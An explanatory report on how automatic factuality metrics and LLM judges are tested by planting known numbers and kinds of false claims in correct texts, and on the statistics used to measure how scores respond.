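# Testing factuality metrics with known amounts of false content

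## What is a factuality metric, and why test it with planted errors?

A factuality metric scores a text by how much of its content is true or supported by a given source. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores to rank models, filter training data and support claims about safety. Checking by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about four dollars for each short biography that human annotators checked, and estimated that checking 6,500 would have cost $26,000. Automatic metrics are far cheaper but make their own mistakes. One way to find those mistakes is to plant errors of known number and kind in a text and see whether the score falls as it should.

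### Truth and support by a source

A statement can be true even if the source doesn't support it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and distinguished faithfulness from factuality. A summary is faithful if everything in it follows from the article, and factual if it is right about the world. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but doesn't give the year of the election. A summary that puts the election in 2016 is therefore unfaithful but correct on that point. Journalists often add such background. Annotators found unsupported material in 76.9% of the summaries written by the BBC's own writers, which Maynez and colleagues presumed to be accurate. When models added material from outside the article, over 90% of it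 was wrong.

Most metrics measure support, since a program can compare a text with a document but has no direct access to the world. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, adopt this strict definition and argue that truth about the world depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever judges it. Min and colleagues also measure support, but against a much larger source, the English Wikipedia. Such metrics can count gaps and mistakes in the source as errors in the text. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven could be identified as unsupported only by reading the whole Wikipedia page, often because the page did not mention the subject, as with a sentence about Kang Ji-hwan's gifts to charity. In one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. Planted errors usually avoid this problem, because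 a change such as a wrong date contradicts both the source and the world.

### How the main kinds of metric reach a score

A short text with one false date, adapted from an example by Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges*, makes the differences visible:

> The Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on August 4, 1776. The Declaration announced that the thirteen colonies were no longer under British rule.

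The reference text, which also serves as the source here, is identical except that it has "July" where this one has "August".

Word-overlap metrics count the words or phrases that the two texts share. ROUGE, long the standard for summaries, calculates what share of the reference's runs of one, two or more consecutive words also occur in the text. The example scores 24 out of 25 (0.96) with single words and 22 out of 24 (0.92) with pairs of words. An accurate paraphrase can score much lower. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and two other overlap metrics rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

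BERTScore, their alternative, compares meanings. A language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words as well. The cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as the similarity of the tokens. Let the reference have $m$ tokens with vectors $r_1,\dots,r_m$, and the text $n$ tokens with vectors $t_1,\dots,t_n$. Each token of the reference pairs with the most similar token of the text, and the average similarity over all pairs is the recall score:

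$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1\le j\le n}\cos(r_i,t_j)$$

A precision score does the same starting from the text, and the usual final score, F1, combines the two. In the example, "July" would most likely pair with "August". Names of months appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are probably close together and the score hardly changes.

A question-answering metric uses one model to pick out phrases in the text and write questions that those phrases answer. Another model answers the same questions from the source, and the metric compares the two sets of answers and combines the results. For example, the answer to "When did Congress adopt the Declaration?" is August 4 in the text but July 4 in the source, which is a mismatch. The answer to a question about whose rule had ended is "British" in both. The result depends heavily on which questions the first model writes.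 Maynez and colleagues show a nonsensical summary in which a coal mine collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer, coal, agreed with the article.

Entailment metrics use a classifier for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one passage entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Some give the classifier the whole source and the whole text, and use the probability of entailment as the score. SummaC, a metric for summaries, pairs every sentence of the text with every sentence of the source and keeps the highest entailment score for each sentence of the text. Its simpler version then averages these scores. If the classifier works, the sentence with the false date scores close to 0 and the other close to 1, so the average is about 0.5. In a text of twenty sentences, the same false date would lower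 the average by only about 0.05.

FActScore breaks the text down further, into what Min and colleagues call atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each (claims, in the usage of this report). A language model writes the list of claims. For every claim the automatic version then retrieves passages from the source, and a model decides whether they support it. For a text $y$ with the list of claims $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is the supported share:

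$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{I}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model's overall score is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers. The example might split into four claims: Congress adopted the Declaration, the adoption took place on August 4, 1776, the Declaration concerned thirteen colonies, and it announced the end of British rule. Three of the four have support, so the score is 75%. ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 study contained about 35 claims each, so replacing one true claim with a false one would have lowered a biography's score by about three points.

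The formula rests on three assumptions: support is never debatable, all claims matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three. It also does not penalize omissions, so a text that leaves out the date scores 100%.

RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that look up documents before they answer, includes a "factual correctness" score that does register omissions. It splits both the answer and a reference answer into claims. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer supports. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. When the answer gives the false date, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. When it omits the date, precision rises to 1, recall stays at 0.75 and F1 rises to about 0.86.

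To use an LLM judge, the evaluator prompts a large model with the question, the answer and perhaps a reference, and asks for a grade or a verdict instead of calculating a score. No rule sets how much a wrong month lowers the grade, so on a five-point scale the same error might lead to a 4 or a 2, or go unnoticed. Gharsallah and colleagues list sensitivity to prompt wording among the known concerns, along with circularity when the judge and the model being evaluated share biases.

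Rubrics start from the question. Someone, or another model, lists what a good answer must contain, and a grader checks the answer against the list. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method from research on search engines, which uses "nuggets", minimal pieces of useful information labelled "vital" or "okay". A grader will catch the false date in the example if the rubric requires July 4, 1776, but will give the example full marks if the rubric covers only who adopted the Declaration and what it announced.

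### Agreement with human labels

The usual way to validate a factuality metric is to have people label a set of texts and measure how well the metric's scores agree with the labels. Maynez and colleagues did this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with human judgments of faithfulness was 0.431 for entailment, 0.197 for single-word ROUGE, 0.190 for BERTScore and 0.044 for question answering.

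Two years later, TRUE, by Honovich and colleagues, broadened the comparison to 11 existing human-annotated datasets from summarization, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing. It reduced every annotation to a binary label for whether the text is consistent with its source. Many earlier validations had correlated the average scores of whole systems with human ratings, which shows little about how well a metric judges a single text. TRUE instead reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen consistent text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation).

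Of the 12 metrics in the study, two entailment metrics had the highest averages, 81.5 and 81.4, followed by Q², a question-answering metric, at 80.7. BERTScore averaged 71.4 and simple word overlap 63.8. Averaging the scores of the three best metrics raised the result to 86.0. Question answering did well here but had a near-zero correlation in the earlier study, which suggests that a family of metrics shouldn't be judged by one member. The 2022 version also ran on much larger models, and the tasks differed.

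These figures show that some metrics separate good texts from bad ones better than others, but not whether a score changes with the amount of error. SummEval, one of the 11 datasets, had expert ratings of consistency from 1 to 5, and TRUE counts a summary as consistent only if every expert gave it a 5. A summary with one wrong date and a summary with ten invented facts therefore get the same label, and a metric that scored both at 0.3 could still get a perfect result.

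A single figure also doesn't show which errors a metric misses. Honovich and colleagues knew of schemes that sort errors by type, but most of the datasets had no such labels. To learn more, they read 180 examples on which at least one of the three best metrics had failed. In 21 of them the inconsistency was subtle, and they point out that a metric that averages over the parts of a text can give a high score when only a small part is wrong. Reading individual failures is useful, but it doesn't show how often a metric misses wrong dates compared with wrong names.

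Another difficulty with natural texts is that those with errors also differ from those without in other ways. On BEGIN, a dialogue dataset, plain word overlap scored 86.4, better than any of the three leading metrics, because ungrounded replies there happened to share far fewer words with their sources. On PAWS, whose creators swapped words around so that true and false paraphrases look alike, word overlap scored 51.1, about chance level. The labels can also be wrong. Honovich and colleagues found annotation errors in 10 of 100 randomly drawn examples, and in 35 of the 80 examples that all three leading metrics had got wrong.

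### Planted errors and the model from software testing

Planting errors deals with several of these problems at once. The experimenter starts with a correct text, the original, and makes a copy, the altered text, that differs only by the planted errors. Topic, style and length stay nearly the same, so little besides the errors could explain a difference between the two scores. The experimenter also knows what kind of error went in and where, and can add more step by step. Gharsallah and colleagues argue that adding errors gradually matters most for the RAGAS-type scores and LLM judges now in routine use, because earlier tests had mostly checked whether a metric can tell consistent from inconsistent text. Gabriel and colleagues had already tried graded errors on older summarization metrics in *GO FIGURE* (2021).

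The idea has a precedent in software engineering called mutation testing. When a program passes a set of test cases, the program may be correct, or the tests may be weak. In 1971 Richard Lipton, then a student, proposed in a term paper to find out which by putting faults into the program on purpose and seeing whether the tests caught them. Researchers generally cite *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as the founding paper.

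Jia and Harman describe the procedure in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (2011). A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. Suppose a program opens an account if the password and the security code are both right, and a mutant has "or" in place of "and". A test that enters both correctly gets the same result from the program and the mutant, so the mutant survives. A test with the right password and a wrong code gets different results, so it "kills" the mutant. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that could be killed. Some mutants can't be killed because they behave like the original program on every input, and no algorithm can identify all of these. Offutt and Untch stress in *Mutation 2000* that the score measures the quality of the tests, and that any checking of the program is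 a side effect.

With a factuality metric, the original text corresponds to the program, the altered text to the mutant, and the metric to the tests. A surviving mutant is an altered text whose score did not fall. The analogy is imperfect because tests pass or fail, while most metrics return a number, so one can also check whether the score falls far enough.

Mutation testing also relies on two hypotheses about programs. The "competent programmer hypothesis", as stated in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980), holds that a capable programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one, which is why mutation testing uses small changes. The "coupling effect" is the observation by DeMillo and colleagues that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. Experiments on small programs support it.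 Jia and Harman report that tests written to kill mutants with a single change killed over 99% of those with two or three changes. These results don't show that the same holds for text. A metric that catches a wrong month may still miss a wrong cause, and whether planted errors resemble the ones models make needs separate evidence, as it has for mutants and real bugs.

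## How is a text given a known amount of false content?

To plant errors, an experimenter chooses an original text, finds the facts in it, decides which to falsify, writes the false versions and checks the result. Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Mirage?*, did this for 81,275 passages from popular Wikipedia pages. The language model GPT-4 split one passage, about the Amazon rainforest, into five claims, including that Brazil contains 60% of the forest. The model replaced this with the claim that most of the forest lies in Peru, a plausible error because Peru does have part of it. It then wrote a paraphrase of the passage from the true claims, and a second text that matches the paraphrase except for the false claim. The paraphrase serves as the original because a model under test might recognize Wikipedia's wording from its training data. Linguists later checked a sample of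 the results.

The original text should be free of errors, but experimenters differ in how thoroughly they check this. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used records of AI agents handling patient files and kept only those that passed both a benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, started from answers that OpenAI's o3 model gave to medical questions and did not check that they were correct.

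Grammar software can find the facts by marking names, numbers and verbs, or a language model can list the claims. Researchers may then choose which facts to falsify at random, favor the most important ones or follow a list of error types. Not every error type fits every text. For example, an answer that mentions no drug can't contain a wrong dose. Farrow and colleagues had two models independently check whether an error type applied, and inserted the error only if both found that it did.

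### Errors written by rules

The easiest way to add errors to a text is with a set of rules. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) used software to label the names, verbs and adjectives in summaries of news articles and conversations. Their program then swapped a name for another of the same kind, changed "he" to "she", negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its antonym. In one summary, "powerful" pain relief drugs became "weak" ones.

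Changing a text by rule leaves an exact record of what changed, but the result may not make sense. Another summary described a meeting between Leo Varadkar, then the Irish Taoiseach, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Swapping the two nationalities produced a "Canadian Taoiseach". Only Ireland's head of government has that title, so a reader can spot the error without checking the article.

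Rule-based edits work better on structured records than on prose. Ghafouri multiplied or divided a medication dose by ten, or deleted the laboratory check required before an order, and both edits leave a record that looks normal.

### Errors written by people

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to plant errors in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each worker had to introduce a single error with as small an edit as possible. For 100 summaries, Ma and colleagues requested seven versions each, one per error type. Six of the types concern the predicate (what happened), an entity (who or what was involved) or a circumstance (when, where or for how long). Each of these errors is either intrinsic, reusing information from the article, or extrinsic, bringing in something new. The seventh type is a coreference error, such as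 a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. This produced 693 pairs of original and edited summaries. For another 100 summaries, the workers could plant any error they liked, which added 196 pairs for a total of 889.

Even people sometimes planted the wrong type of error. Ma and colleagues checked every edit of the first part by hand and relabelled the 16% that did not match the requested type. For example, a worker who was asked to falsify a circumstance changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million, which is an entity error under the paper's definitions. Of the 196 edits in which workers were free to choose the error, all but 5 fitted one of the seven types.

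Some of the free edits were subtler than the requested ones. One article was about thieves who got into a London vault through a "communal" elevator shaft. A worker told to plant an extrinsic entity error changed the shaft to a staircase, and 9 of 12 metrics gave the altered summary a lower score. A worker without such instructions changed "communal" to "private", and only 4 metrics gave that summary a lower score. Catching the second error requires inferring that a shaft serving several businesses isn't private.

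Ma and colleagues compared the 12 metrics in two ways. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the altered summary scores lower than its own original (the detection rate, in the terms of this report). The area under the ROC curve, which TRUE also used, compares originals and altered summaries across all articles. These are some of the results for the 693 pairs:

| Metric | Consistency (%) | Area under the ROC curve (%) |
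|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| CoCo | 90.8 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| ROUGE (pairs of words) | 67.2 | 53.2 |
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.2 |

BARTScore and CoCo, which use the probability that a language model assigns to the summary, were the most consistent. QAFactEval and Q², which use question answering, were best at separating faithful from unfaithful summaries, although Q² had the second-lowest consistency of all 12 metrics.

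Consistency and the area under the curve can disagree. Suppose a metric gives one original 0.9 and its altered copy 0.8, and gives another original 0.5 and its altered copy 0.4. Each altered copy scores lower than its own original, so consistency is 100%. But the altered copy with 0.8 scores higher than the original with 0.5, so the original ranks higher in only three of the four possible comparisons, and the area under the curve is 75%. Such a metric can be used to identify the better of two versions of a text, but it is much less useful for flagging faulty texts in a mixed collection, because no single cutoff separates them from the sound ones.

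### Errors written by language models

Language models can write fluent errors in far larger numbers. To avoid trivial errors, Scirè and colleagues told GPT-4 not to change dates, numbers or names and not to simply negate a verb. These instructions exclude many of the edits that rule-based methods make, so results from the two methods may not be comparable.

Five linguists checked 1,750 items from each step of the process. They found that 98.55% of the false claims contradicted the true ones. Some of the failures only replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "authored" with "wrote", or a "milder" winter with a "warmer" one. Writing the claims into a full text was harder, and 89.2% of the altered texts represented their lists of claims correctly. Some included the false detail but also left out a true one.

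*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) ran into similar problems when it used GPT-4 Turbo to plant errors in 22 categories. Sometimes the model strayed from the requested error or made one in the wrong style. At other times it described the error in its explanation but left it out of the text. Students therefore compared every altered answer with its original and decided whether it deserved a lower score.

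### Graded levels in the EURECOM pipeline

Gharsallah and colleagues, at the French research institute EURECOM, built a pipeline that takes a question and a correct answer and produces five versions of the answer, A0 to A4, with different degrees of falsehood. Their main experiment used 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers mostly from Wikipedia.

A language model first paraphrases the answer to produce A0, which should contain no errors. A parser then marks phrases likely to contain facts, such as objects, dates, numbers and descriptions. It skips the subjects of sentences, because changing a subject could disrupt the whole answer. A filter removes phrases that share a content word with the question. The language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the pipeline keeps a top share of them, for example the top 80%.

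The pipeline then divides these phrases into four groups. With eight phrases ranked from 1 to 8, the groups might be 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5, so that each contains a more important and a less important fact. The pipeline shuffles the groups and has the model falsify one group to make A1. To make A2, the model falsifies a second group in the text of A1, and so on up to A4, which contains all the errors.

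Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro, a co-author of the paper, writes on the project page that 80% of the facts are false at A4. If the groups are of equal size, the share would be about 20% at A1, 40% at A2 and 60% at A3. These percentages apply only to the phrases that the pipeline ranked. The share of false claims in the whole answer can be lower, because the parser and the filter exclude some facts before the ranking.

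The paper's main example is an answer to the question of who the United States won its independence from. The original version says that Independence Day celebrates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776, that the colonies were no longer under British rule, and that Congress had voted for independence on July 2.

| Level | Changes added at this level |
|---|---|
| A0 | None |
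| A1 | "July 4" becomes "August 5" |
| A2 | "1776" becomes "1781", "on this day" becomes "on that moment", "two days earlier" becomes "several days earlier" |
| A3 | "a federal holiday" becomes "an unofficial event", "the adoption" becomes "a proposal", "July 2" becomes "August 2" |
| A4 | "the Declaration" becomes "the drafting", "United States of America" becomes "United States of the Colonies", "British" becomes "Spanish" |

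The correct answer, Britain, stays in the text until A4, so a grader who looked only for that answer would be right to pass A3 and fail A4. In other examples the decisive fact changes at a different level, because the pipeline shuffles the groups. When the question is who wrote the text of "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", the songwriter's name is already wrong at A1. When it is when Korea was divided, the year changes at A3. An answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate still names the vice president at A4, although much of the detail around it is false. Texts with the same label can therefore differ in whether they answer their question correctly.

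### The blind comparison with an expert

To validate the levels, Gharsallah and colleagues had a human expert write versions A0 to A4 for 20 questions. Two evaluators compared the expert's version of each level with the pipeline's, without knowing which was which. They chose the one that fitted the level better, or marked both as good or both as bad. Almost every comparison at A0 was a tie, so the analysis covers only the 80 pairs from A1 to A4.

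Both evaluators marked both versions as good in 32 of the 80 pairs. The evaluators preferred opposite versions in only two pairs. Gharsallah and colleagues scored a preference for the pipeline as 1, a preference for the expert as −1 and a tie or mixed verdict as 0. The mean was 0.125. Its lower confidence bound, 0.025, was above −0.1, the limit they had set in advance for calling the pipeline no worse than the expert.

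The reported 82.5% tie rate includes pairs in which one evaluator had a preference and the other marked both as good. The published counts give a mean of 0.125 only if such pairs count as preferences, with 27 for the pipeline and 17 for the expert. The other 36 pairs (45%) would then be ties or pairs on which the evaluators had opposite preferences.

The evaluators also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. They gave the same verdict on 41 pairs, compared with about 36 expected by chance, given how often each evaluator used each verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.113. A low kappa is understandable if the two versions are about equally good, because the remaining preferences are then largely a matter of taste. It could also mean that the evaluators understood the levels differently.

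The test was small, with 20 questions, one expert and two evaluators, but it suggests that the pipeline's errors suited the levels about as well as the expert's. It doesn't show that the step from A1 to A2 is as large as the step from A3 to A4. The evaluators also knew which level each pair belonged to, so the test doesn't show whether they could have ordered the five versions themselves.

### Number, share and severity

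The level of false content can mean the number of errors, the share of claims that are false, or how serious the errors are. One error planted in a text of 5 true claims makes 20% of the claims false. In a text of 30 true claims, one error makes only 3.3% false, and it takes six to reach 20%. With one error in each text, a score that reports the share of supported claims, such as FActScore, should fall to 80% for the short text and 96.7% for the long one.

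Gabriel and colleagues set the number of errors and point out that the effect of a given number depends on the length of the summaries. Scirè and colleagues plant one error per passage. The passages average 8.4 claims, so the share of false claims is about 12%. *DREAM* (2026), a framework for evaluating research reports written by AI systems, sets this share directly. Its test uses batches of 15 claims, so a share of 0.2 means 3 false claims and 12 true ones. The share is exact because the metrics receive the claims as a ready-made list.

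In running text, the share of false content also depends on how a metric splits the text into claims. At A1, the answer about "Jeanie" replaces Stephen Foster and his birth and death dates with Henry Bishop and different dates. An experimenter might count this as one edit, while a metric might extract separate claims about the songwriter, his birth and his death.

Texts with the same number and share of errors can still differ in how severe those errors are. Ghafouri sorts errors into four tiers of potential harm, using fixed rules that no clinician has reviewed. A dose ten times too high is in the top tier and a dose ten times too low is in the tier below, though each is a single wrong number.

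The EURECOM levels differ mainly in how many errors they contain. Every group mixes important and minor facts, so the later errors are no more serious on average than the earlier ones, although the project page describes the mistakes as increasingly serious. If a score drops sharply at A4 in the Independence Day example, the cause could be the total number of errors or the specific error that replaces Britain with Spain. Separating these explanations would require texts with the same number of errors but different severity.

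### When the achieved level differs from the intended one

Some edits add little or no false content. In the Senate answer, "a total of 264 times" becomes "approximately 264 times", which is hardly false. A text may also contain nothing that a rule can change. Gabriel and colleagues allowed at most one, two or three errors per summary at levels 1, 2 and 3, and reported how many they had actually planted. For name and pronoun errors in one-sentence BBC summaries, level 1 averaged 0.59 errors, with about 41% of summaries unchanged, and level 3 averaged 1.61.

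Unchanged texts make a metric look less sensitive than it is. If a metric took 10 points off every summary that contained an error, the average at level 1 would fall by only 5.9 points. Tests of AI agents, systems in which a language model operates software tools, can have the same problem. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), 55 of the 450 runs meant to include tool faults (12.2%) had none, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. The average task-completion score was 6.93 in those runs and 2.72 in the runs with faults. Experimenters can avoid the problem by recording the achieved level for each text and using it in the analysis.

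Other edits contradict the rest of the text. In version A1 of the Independence Day answer, Congress adopts the Declaration on August 5, having voted "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could notice the conflict without knowing any history. Version A3 moves the vote to August 2, which removes this contradiction but increases the number of errors. The answer about "Jeanie" names Henry Bishop as the songwriter and then states that Foster composed it. Gharsallah and colleagues write that evaluators should reject such versions, but they don't know how common these versions are. Ghafouri reduces the risk of contradictions by updating the agent's final answer whenever it mentions a value that the planted error has changed.

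The original may also contain errors. If 3 of its 30 claims are false, one planted error raises the false share from 10% to 13.3%, not from 0 to 3.3%. Ma and colleagues left out the BBC summaries because Maynez and colleagues had found so much unsupported material in them. Ma and colleagues accept that some of the originals they used may be unfaithful too, but argue that the altered version is always worse. Doddapaneni and colleagues make a similar argument, because they check only whether the score goes down.

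This works for the direction of a change, but not for false alarms. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested LLM judges on answers based on retrieved passages. In one case, a judge flagged an answer that did not contain the planted false claim but appeared to contain a different error, so the flag may not have been a false alarm. A wrong label for the planted error can also make a judge's correct decision look like a false alarm, so human reviewers checked both the labels and the judges' decisions against the passages.

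### Checks and controls

A program can check for changes that the experimenter didn't intend. Farrow and colleagues require the model that plants an error to list its edits, and a program verifies that these edits account for every difference between the original and edited answers. This catches a model that rewrites another sentence without listing the change, or lists an edit it didn't make. The program can't detect when two words mean the same thing, such as "authored" and "wrote", so an LLM then checks that the intended error is present and could affect diagnosis or treatment. Farrow and colleagues retry a failed answer once before discarding it.

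Experts can review the edits to catch any that are true, trivial or implausible. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the medical pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers of a pair agreed on 81 pairs, so even specialists often disagree about whether a planted error matters.

Neither kind of check shows whether a metric responds to the falsehood or to any change in the text. Harmless edits control for this. Ghafouri made 60 of them by reordering fields or adding a trailing zero to a number, and Doddapaneni and colleagues collected 516, many of them paraphrases. Gharsallah and colleagues have a paraphrase in A0 but no harmless edits to compare with A1 to A4, and they name adding them as a next step.

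The planting method can also leave traces. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting failures of AI agents, tests for this with a simple detector that looks only for signs of how the errors were planted. If the detector can tell altered runs from clean ones, the benchmark treats the planting method as flawed. For summaries, one could train a classifier to tell altered summaries from originals without showing it the articles. If the classifier could do this from phrases such as "Canadian Taoiseach", a metric could reach a high detection rate on the altered summaries without comparing them with the source.

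## How is a metric's response to false content calculated?

Experimenters calculate sensitivity with several statistics, and the same scores can look very sensitive by one and almost insensitive by another. The reasons are easiest to see with the share of claims that a metric judges to be supported, as in FActScore, because this score's behavior follows from a formula.

### The expected curve for a share of claims

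Let $q$ be the share of claims in a text that are false. Let $a$ be the probability that the metric accepts a true claim, and $b$ the probability that it accepts a false one. True claims make up $1-q$ of the text and add $a(1-q)$ to the expected score, while false claims add $bq$. The sum is

$$E[\text{score}]=a(1-q)+bq=a-(a-b)q$$

The metric's score, plotted against the share of false claims, is a straight line from $a$ for a text without errors to $b$ for a text in which everything is false. Its slope is $b-a$. A perfect metric has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so each additional percentage point of false claims lowers the score by one point. A metric that accepts every claim has $a=b=1$ and gives every text 100%.

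Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same line for the share of answers that an LLM judge marks as correct. They draw it for a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Here are the expected scores for a metric with those values, next to those for a much weaker metric that accepts 85% of false claims:

| Share of false claims | Score if $a=0.9$, $b=0.3$ | Score if $a=0.9$, $b=0.85$ |
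|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 78% | 89% |
| 40% | 66% | 88% |
| 60% | 54% | 87% |
| 80% | 42% | 86% |

The formula is much older than LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship, and epidemiologists use it to relate the share of people who test positive to the share who are ill. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) denotes the difference $a-b$ by $J$. Solving the formula for $q$ gives a corrected score, but the correction is unreliable when $J$ is small.

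A metric that is sensitive to false content can still misestimate the share of true claims. The stronger metric in the table scores a completely true text at only 90% and a text with 20% true claims at 42%. Lee and colleagues show that such a judge scores too low when more than 75% of the answers are correct and too high when fewer are.

The line is straight only if $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every level. If the errors added later are easier to spot, $b$ falls and the curve gets steeper. If a planted error contradicts a true sentence nearby and the metric rejects both, $a$ falls. The value of $b$ is an average over error types. If wrong dates and wrong causes are equally common, a metric that catches every wrong date and no wrong cause has the same line as one that catches half of each, so experimenters need a separate curve for each error type to tell the two metrics apart. No such formula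 exists for an LLM judge that grades whole texts from 1 to 5, so experimenters have to measure the shape of its curve.

### Correlation shows order, slope shows size

Many studies summarize the curve with Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. It is −1 if the score falls along an exact line as the level rises, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. If $\beta$ is the slope of the best-fitting line, and $s_{\text{level}}$ and $s_{\text{score}}$ are the standard deviations of the levels and the scores, then

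$$r=\beta\,\frac{s_{\text{level}}}{s_{\text{score}}}$$

In the table above, both columns lie exactly on a line. A shallower slope reduces the spread of the scores in the same proportion, so the size of the slope cancels out and $r$ is −1 for both. But when 80% of a text's claims are false, the first metric's score drops by 48 points and the second's by 4. The correlation shows that the average scores are in the right order and evenly spaced, but the slope is needed to show how far they fall.

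Gabriel and colleagues correlated the number of errors planted in a summary (at most one, two or three) with a metric's average score at each level. For name and pronoun errors in one-sentence BBC summaries, the average BERTScore fell from 83.53 at level 1 to 83.21 at level 3, while the average for FEQA, a question-answering metric, fell from 23.20 to 15.81. Both correlations round to −1.00, although FEQA's average fell by many more points.

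A fall in raw points can also mislead, because different metrics' scores span different ranges. Gabriel and colleagues scored both the original summaries and a random, unrelated summary, which gives a range for each metric. BERTScore gave the originals 83.76 and the unrelated text 80.08, so its fall of 0.32 points covers about 9% of its range, while FEQA's fall covers about 28% of its own.

The p-values in such an analysis are hard to interpret. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the score had no relationship with the level. With three points, $r$ must be beyond ±0.997 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With four points the threshold is ±0.950, and with five it is ±0.878. BLANC-Help, a metric based on guessing hidden words, fell at every level in the same test and had a correlation of −0.99, but its p-value was 0.09. The averages came from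 500 summaries, but the calculation treats them as three observations, so 5,000 summaries would not have lowered the threshold. A small p-value shows that the three averages lie very close to a line, not that the response is large. *Just ClozE!* (2022) nevertheless concludes from negative correlations and small p-values on this benchmark that its metric is sensitive to errors.

### Averaging before or after the correlation

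Averaging the scores at each level removes the differences between texts before the correlation is calculated. Suppose the scores of individual texts at the same level have a standard deviation of 12 points. If $r$ is calculated from the individual texts at the five levels in the table, it is about −0.82 for the stronger metric and about −0.12 for the weaker one. The two metrics no longer look alike, but $r$ now depends on both the size of the response and the amount of scatter, so a metric with half the slope and half the scatter of the stronger one would also get about −0.82.

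Some of that scatter has nothing to do with errors. A metric may give texts about obscure people lower scores than texts about famous ones, even if it takes off the same number of points for each error. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes two options from machine translation, where researchers compare metrics with human ratings. They can pool all the texts, or calculate a correlation for each source sentence and average the results. In a test with planted errors, the second method means calculating one correlation per original, across its altered copies. This removes the differences between originals, but it also gives a text whose score falls by 2 points in perfect order the same weight as one whose score falls by 50.

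Pearson's $r$ also depends on how the levels are numbered. Coding A0 to A4 as 0 to 4 treats the steps as equal, although the share of false claims may rise unevenly. Extreme values can dominate the result. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which adding one distant point raises Pearson's $r$ to 0.99, while Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the values, is 0.82.

### Kendall's tau and tied scores

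To calculate Kendall's tau, one compares the scores at every pair of levels. Five versions of a text make ten pairs. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs in which the score rises with the level, minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. A score that falls at every step has a tau of −1, even if the steps are tiny or uneven. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both tau and Pearson's $r$ when order and linearity both matter.

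Tau is ambiguous when scores tie, which happens often with judges that use a five-point scale. Suppose a judge lowers its score only at the last level, giving the five versions of an answer, from least to most altered, the scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2. Six of the ten pairs are ties, and in the other four the more altered text gets the lower score. The simplest version of tau divides by all ten pairs and gives −0.40. A version that leaves out ties gives −1. Tau-b, a common choice in statistical software, adjusts for ties and gives −0.63. The organizers of the main yearly competition for translation metrics have switched between several versions, so a reported tau is hard to interpret without its formula.

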